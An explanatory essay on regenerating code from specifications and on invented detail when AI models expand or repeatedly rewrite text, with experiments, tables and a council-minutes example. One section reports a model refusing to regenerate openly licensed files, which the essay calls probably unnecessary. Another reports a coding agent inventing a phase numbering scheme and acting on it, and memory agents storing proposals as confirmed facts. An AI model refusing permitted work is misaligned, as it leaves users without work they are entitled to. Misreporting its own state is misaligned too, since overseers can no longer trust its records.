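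A description can still help if it contains something the code doesn't show. In one hand-written example, a program was supposed to apply access rules in order of priority, but the code applied the first rule that matched. Agents that read a description of the intended behaviour implemented it correctly in all four attempts. With documentation from a tool called OpenWiki, they failed all four times. The documentation accurately described the code as ignoring priority, but that was the behaviour that needed to change.

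### Refusals to reproduce known source

These experiments also provide rare direct evidence of a model refusing an expansion task. Arman and Molybog report that when a file had many copies online, the model sometimes recognised the source from its description and refused to generate the file. They excluded the files that caused refusals but don't say how many there were. None of the eleven SymPy files caused a refusal.

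The model apparently refused to write the file because its output would match the original too closely, which is almost the opposite of refusing because the original can't be known. This fits the copyright explanation better than the honesty one, but nobody compared public code with private code. The refusals also may not have come from the model itself. Google's Gemini service can cut off a response when a filter finds that it repeats known material, and this could look much the same to a user.

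Much widely copied source code has an open-source licence that allows copying under certain conditions, so many of these refusals are probably unnecessary. A user could ask for a new implementation with the same behaviour instead of the original file, but no one seems to have tested whether this helps.

### Behaviour and structure

Two programs can pass the same tests but have different designs. One might split its code among twenty files, while the other puts everything in one. *The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour and design separately.

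The researchers had models write three documents about each of 29 Python libraries: a statement of what its users want, a list of requirements and a description of its architecture. A coding agent then rebuilt each library, either from the first document alone or from all three. In both conditions, the agent also got 30% of the tests and a contract naming the modules (code files), classes and functions that the tests use. The researchers kept the remaining tests for grading.

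The rebuilt libraries passed 33.7% of the held-out tests with the statement of intent alone and 35.8% with all three documents. The difference isn't statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 5.8.

To compare designs, Sas and colleagues used the modules that the contract didn't name. If *A* is the set of modules the agent wrote, *R* the original set and *C* the set in the contract, then

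$$P = \frac{|(A \cap R) \setminus C|}{|A \setminus C|}, \qquad R_{\text{rec}} = \frac{|(A \cap R) \setminus C|}{|R \setminus C|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR_{\text{rec}}}{P+R_{\text{rec}}}.$$

Suppose the contract leaves out four of the original modules, and the agent writes three modules, two of which match omitted ones. Precision *P* is 2/3, recall is 1/2, and F1 is about 0.57.

Module F1 rose from 0.54 with the statement of intent to 0.63 with all three documents, a significant difference. This comparison covers 24 libraries, because the contract already named every module in the other five. The extra documents therefore helped the agent recover the design but did not clearly improve the code's behaviour.

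Part of the reason may be that the models wrote the documents from a map of which parts of the code depend on which, plus files such as the README, and never read the full source. That map contains much more about structure than about what each function does in unusual cases. The step limit may also have contributed. The agent used all 1,000 allowed steps in 69% of runs, and it passed only about half of the tests it could see.

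*Closing the Loop* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that describing a project's structure can also help the rebuilt code behave correctly. It compared projects rebuilt from official documentation with projects rebuilt from a detailed map of what each part does, where it belongs and what it depends on. With GPT-5-mini, projects rebuilt from the map covered 98.5% of the original's categories of function and passed 86.0% of the tests, compared with 74.2% and 52.6% for those rebuilt from documentation.

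Besides supplying information, the map gave the agent an order of work and kept it going until every part was done. The agent with the documentation decided for itself when to stop, and it wrote less than a quarter as much code. Removing information from the map itself allowed a fairer comparison. For one project, scikit-learn, the share of tests passed fell from 82.8% to 74.1% when the researchers removed the details of individual functions, and to 65.3% when they also removed the details of files.

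The right target depends on who needs the code. People who only use a library care about its behaviour. A team that has to maintain it may also want the same files in the same places. The team should ask for that explicitly, since ordinary tests won't check it.

### A summary is not a specification

A specification has to include whatever a programmer would otherwise get wrong, however minor it looks, whereas a summary keeps what matters most to its readers. For example, "Turns text into a comment" is a good summary of the function that broke the script, but a specification of that function must also list the punctuation marks.

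In *Specification-Based Code—Text—Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution*, Grynets, Piznak and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that a code summary may omit details needed for regeneration, while a specification should record conditions, inputs, outputs, side effects and dependencies. In this respect, a specification is closer than a summary to Shannon's reduced text, which kept the letters that the reader would have guessed wrong.

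*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) tested the difference on 72 code changes that developers at Meta had made with an AI assistant. A model read each change and the conversation behind it, then wrote a specification. A new agent, which had seen neither, tried to make the same change from the specification. For comparison, another agent worked from the summary the developer had written for the change's reviewers.

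In one case, a developer had rewritten a tool that deletes old records. The summary clearly described the main idea, which was to check which records exist before deleting them. But it omitted two rules, that the tool must count a failed read separately from a failed deletion and that it should skip a customer only when both of two lists are empty. The agent with the summary got both wrong, and its code didn't compile. The specification included both rules and the exact number to return for each outcome, and the agent that used it passed every check.

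Paltenghi and Chandra call such details "undiscoverable facts", because an agent can't work them out from the existing project. The specification can leave out what the agent can find there, such as naming conventions and build settings. It can also let the agent choose how to write the code. This makes the task easier than rebuilding a program from nothing, where the specification would need to include much more.

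They scored each result out of 6, with 3 points for tests, 2 for a list of required behaviours and 1 for an overall judgement:

| Text given to the agent | Average length in characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's summary | 2,129 | 4.23 |
| Short specification | 2,117 | 4.81 |
| Standard specification | 6,960 | 5.06 |
| Specification that keeps code details | 11,836 | 5.55 |

The short specifications were about as long as the summaries but scored higher, so content mattered as well as length. The longest version scored best partly because it copied much of the code. It contained 62.6% of the distinctive names and values in the original change, compared with 38.6% for the standard version.

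The tests make up half the score but were its weakest part, since the old code already passed them for 58% of the changes. The list of required behaviours was much stricter, and the old code never met all of it. Reweighting the parts hardly changed the gap between summaries and standard specifications.

When a specification failed, the researchers had a model compare the new code with the original and rewrite the specification, up to three times. Keeping the best version of each specification raised the average score from 5.06 to 5.74. Some of that gain is luck, since keeping the best of several attempts can never lower the score. The researchers also told the model which required behaviours the code had failed, then graded the new version against the same list of behaviours.

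*Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) uses a similar loop to improve documentation. A model generates code from the documentation, compares it with the original code, and adds the missing details to the documentation. The loop stops when the model judges the two pieces of code equivalent. Because the same model writes and judges the code, it could overlook its own mistakes.

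Agreement between rebuilt versions of a program isn't good evidence that they are right. Paltenghi and Chandra found that when two agents working from the same specification both failed, their code was nearly as similar as when both succeeded. The agents tended to make the same wrong guesses about gaps in the specification.

The missing facts sometimes come from a source other than the specification. In *SWE-Recreation* (2026), an agent gets no written specification and has to learn what an application does by using it. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), agents rebuild a program's core functions without access to its original source code, but they are given a public specification and three worked examples.

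### Building from a full specification

In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents can build whole projects from thorough specifications. They wrote specifications for 17 open-source projects in six programming languages. Each specification includes the required behaviour, the unusual cases, and the exact names and error types that other programs rely on. An agent starts with an empty folder and has two hours. It solves a task only if the finished project passes every hidden test.

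One task is to write a program that reads TOML, a format for configuration files. A summary might mention that users can choose how the program converts decimal numbers. The specification also requires that whole numbers skip this conversion and that, if the conversion returns a list, the program raise a different error from the one for invalid TOML.

GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex, solved 15 of the 17 tasks. It narrowly failed the other two, passing 505 of 507 tests in one and 308 of 320 in the other. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 14. No model solved the task of writing a navigation filter in C. Near misses were common among weaker models too. Of 121 finished projects that failed, 95 passed at least 90% of their tests.

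The first 11 projects are well known, and the models had probably seen their code in training. The researchers changed the names, but a model could still recognise a project. They also ran each combination of model and software only once per task, so small differences in rank may be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra solved only 12 tasks when it ran in OpenCode instead of Codex.

These results look far better than Arman and Molybog's average of 0.32, but the gap is a poor measure of how much the models improved because the test conditions differed. The *Zero2Repo* agents could run their code, write their own tests and fix mistakes for up to two hours, whereas Gemini 3.5 Flash had to write each SymPy file without seeing whether it worked. The *Zero2Repo* specifications were also much more complete. Before releasing a task, Yang and colleagues checked that its specification stated every behaviour covered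 by the hidden tests, and corrected it if it didn't.

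## When can invented detail mislead later readers, and how should it be marked?

In July 2013, a German company scanned a construction plan on a Xerox copier, and three rooms marked 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres on the original were all marked 14.13 on the copy. In a cost table, a 65 became an 85. Kriesel, in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, traced the fault to compression. To save space, the copier divided each page into small patches, grouped the ones that looked alike, and stored only one patch from each group. When two different numbers ended up in the same group, the copier printed one of them in both places.

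A lossless version of this method also stores the difference between each patch and its replacement, which serves the same purpose as the letters in Shannon's reduced text. Xerox's software seems not to have stored these differences.

A reader knows to check a blurred digit, but a sharp wrong digit looks like any other. People noticed these errors only because they conflicted with something else on the page. A room marked 14 square metres was clearly larger than its neighbour marked 22, and the figures in the cost table were out of order when they should have been ascending. By then the fault was eight years old and affected hundreds of thousands of machines. Invented minutes are harder to catch because nothing in the council summary contradicts the mention of Ortiz's volunteers.

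### A blurry JPEG or frozen concentrate?

In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the writer Ted Chiang (2023) used the Xerox story to explain chatbots, comparing ChatGPT to a lossy copy of everything online. The model keeps the gist and loses the exact words, but it fills the gaps with grammatical sentences, so the result doesn't look blurred. On this view, hallucinations are compression errors like the copier's wrong numbers, and a reader can find them only by checking the original or knowing the subject.

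Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) replied that a JPEG tries to recreate one particular picture, whereas ChatGPT only has to write a good article, and many different articles would do. The blog compares this to taking the water out of orange juice and adding other water later. The water stands for randomness. In symbols,

$$|p| + \log_2 m \approx K(x),$$

where *K*(*x*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the text *x*, and *p* is a program that describes a set of *m* acceptable texts including *x*. The remaining log₂ *m* bits pick out *x* from the set. A model that may write any acceptable text can choose at random instead.

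In *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, Cho takes a middle position. Cho argues that JPEG and language models are both lossy, but the mismatch that spoils a photograph also lets a language model write good sentences it never saw in training.

The trainee clerk's practice minutes were expanded from a summary, so they contain invented detail. A colleague who finds the file later may mistake it for the official record and treat every invented detail as fact.

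Chiang also suggested that the JPEG comparison would stop applying once models wrote text as good as the text they learned from. Developers now train models on generated text, sometimes with good results, but text that is excellent for training can still be wrong about what Lund said.

### How the terms get lost

Suppose the trainee saves the practice minutes in a shared folder as "Minutes 4 March", but the model's note about invented details stays in the chat. A colleague copies the sentence about volunteers into a briefing on library staffing, and a councillor quotes the briefing in public. The councillor is now wrong about Ortiz, even if the original request was honest.

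Summarising the practice minutes can make this worse. If the new summary mentions the volunteers, it presents them as fact, and any expansion that covers the summary has to include them, even though the first model could have left them out.

AI agents that keep notes on past conversations already lose this kind of information. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found that 86–100% of the unaccepted proposals stored in two agents' long-term memory appeared as confirmed facts. In an example from *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a person's plan to build an academy became a note that she "is actively building" it.

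### What repeated rewriting does

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used a 195-word news item, much like the council minutes, about a city that votes 6-3 to renovate three libraries. They gave the item to Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then did the same with the result, and so on for 100 steps. The researchers ran the chain 100 times.

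On average, about nine of the original's 26 details survived, and most of the others disappeared in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but quotations and hedges such as "likely to increase" were usually gone within a few steps. When the model rewrote the text for a human reader at the end, it restored almost none of the lost details.

The model mostly deleted details rather than inventing them, and the text shrank to about 50 words. Nobody asked it to expand the text back to 195 words, which would have required it to fill the gaps. People who read the final version answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for those who read the original, and only 1% could identify the councilman who had opposed the plan. They also rated the final version as less informative, so they seem to have noticed that something was missing. A full-length expansion would remove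 that clue. In a separate test, readers found relayed texts about artificial sweeteners more credible than the originals.

Errors also accumulate when the text is supposed to stay complete. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and then merging them again. Each edit took place in a new session. After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, they compared the document with the original, where 100 means no loss:

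| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

About 80% of the damage came from a few round trips that each lowered the score by at least 10 points. A document can therefore stay almost intact through several edits and then be badly damaged all at once. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest ones mainly kept it but introduced errors, as the copier did. Newer models would probably do better, since GPT 5.4 came only 16 months after the tested version of GPT 4o. None of the edits involved expanding a summary.

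Some invented details persist. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, a small Llama model repeatedly translated a news item into Thai and back. The original item was about a lorry driver fined for dropping slabs on the road. By round 10 the lorry had become a bus, and by round 50 the story included an explosion, which was still there at round 100.

An agent can also act on details it invented. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a coding agent that had to check 64 files in 16 phases while software condensed its history 138 times. The agent made up a new numbering scheme that included a "Phase 52" and files 203 to 206. It then rechecked finished files under that scheme and searched for a specification that never existed.

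Drift isn't inevitable, though. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, accuracy fell less than a quarter as fast when news items were translated through French instead of Thai. When the researchers removed nearly all randomness from the model's choices, accuracy almost stopped falling after two rounds. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, after an initial drop, most models' paraphrases stayed about equally similar to the original through repeated rounds. But similarity scores can miss a wrong name or number.

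No one seems to have published an experiment that alternates between summarising a text and expanding it to full length while tracking each invented detail. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of what happens to Ortiz's volunteers.

### Minutes, statements, medical notes and quotations

Invented detail does most harm in documents that people consult to find out what happened. A model can still help with their form.

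A model expanding notes into council minutes can write full sentences, add the usual headings and put items in the council's standard order. It has to preserve exact facts, such as names and votes, and the difference between what a councillor suggested and what the council decided, which the agents' memories often lost.

Suppose an officer's notes for a witness statement read, "Saw grey van, possibly a Ford, about 9. Neighbour heard shouting." A model could write, "At 9 o'clock I saw a grey Ford van and heard shouting." This makes the time exact, removes the doubt about the van, and attributes to the witness what only the neighbour heard. A model may complete the sentences, but it should keep every "possibly" and "about" and preserve who saw or heard what. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, points out that many languages require speakers to mark whether they saw something, inferred it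 or were told. English leaves this optional, so a rewrite can drop it and still sound natural.

When expanding a clinical note, a model can write out abbreviations and sort findings under standard headings, but it must not change symptoms, doses, dates or which side of the body is affected. If the note doesn't mention chest pain, the full version shouldn't either, even to rule it out. Rewording alone can also make a note less useful. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) had a model rephrase notes five times in a row. The notes remained about as useful for predicting whether a patient would return to hospital, but became steadily worse for assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on fine detail.

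A model may expand the text around a quotation but should not add anything inside the quotation marks. If the summary records only that Lund objected to the cost, the full version should report the objection without quoting Lund. People often copy a quotation without the rest of the document, so an invented one is especially likely to be separated from any note marking it as invented.

### Ways of marking what the model made up

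Nobody seems to have compared the main methods on the same text. The table gives their likely strengths and weaknesses, based on how people usually copy documents:

| Method | Cost in readability | What survives copying |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the top | One line | Lost when someone copies a single paragraph |
| Brackets around invented facts | Interrupts many sentences | Stays with the sentence unless someone tidies it up |
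| Placeholders | Leaves the text incomplete | Stays, and there is no false detail to copy |
| List of additions | None in the text itself | Lost unless someone copies the list too |
| Machine-readable record | None | Often lost when someone pastes the text elsewhere |

A notice about invented detail has to be where readers will see it. Xerox warned that its copiers could change characters, in a copier's settings panel and in a 300-page manual. Yet Kriesel found that the company's support staff didn't know this could happen, and someone holding a printed copy would have had no reason to check either place.

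The best evidence on marks inside a text comes from Kwon's experiment, which marked 60 doubtful claims with either a bracketed aside, such as "(unconfirmed)", or a labelled field, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". Kwon then asked two Claude models to compress each claim and seven other notes into 25 words or fewer. Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt 30% of the time when it was in a field and 14% when it was in an aside. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56% and 41%. Making the aside longer didn't help.

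These limits are much tighter than those for an ordinary summary, and Kwon tested doubtful claims rather than inventions. The experiment shows which marks survive, but a language model judged the results, so it doesn't show which ones people notice. A mark that survives may still not be enough. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that an agent responded to how confidently a stored statement was worded, not to where it came from.

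Placeholders avoid misleading readers because they contain nothing false, but a later model may fill them in with invented detail if someone asks it to finish the document.

A list of additions should not go at the end of the text, where it may be cut off. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), GPT-6 Luna repeatedly rewrote a growing summary of a user's preferences. One line about a skincare brand moved from 40% to 93% of the way through the summary, then disappeared when the summary exceeded its word limit and the software cut the end. A separate list can last longer if a program supplies it every time. The coding agent that invented "Phase 52" still received all ten facts that its software stored outside the conversation after each of the 138 compressions. The protected channel for exact facts uses the same idea.

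Machine-readable records are most useful to someone who already suspects a problem. Kwon's earlier *FACTWASH* (2026) compares successive versions of a text and reports which rewrite lost a claim's status. An optional check looks for added content, which accounted for 27 of the 29 faulty entries in its labelled examples. On real output, about one warning in four was a false alarm. A watermark helps less because it can show that a model wrote the minutes but not which parts are invented.

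For the council example, labelled brackets work well because the text is short:

> The council met on 4 March [invented: in the town hall]. Ortiz proposed opening the library at 10 [invented: because parents had asked for morning hours]. Lund objected to the cost [invented: and said the council would need another librarian]. [Invented: Ortiz replied that volunteers could cover the desk.] The motion passed 5-2.

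Deleting everything in brackets leaves the original summary word for word, so a simple program can check that the model hasn't changed it. Anyone who copies the whole sentence about volunteers also copies the word "invented".

But the trainee can't practise the format on a text like this, and will probably also want a clean copy. Before making one, the trainee could replace Ortiz and Lund with made-up names and the council with one from a made-up town. If that copy ends up in the wrong folder, it won't mislead anyone about what the real councillors said.
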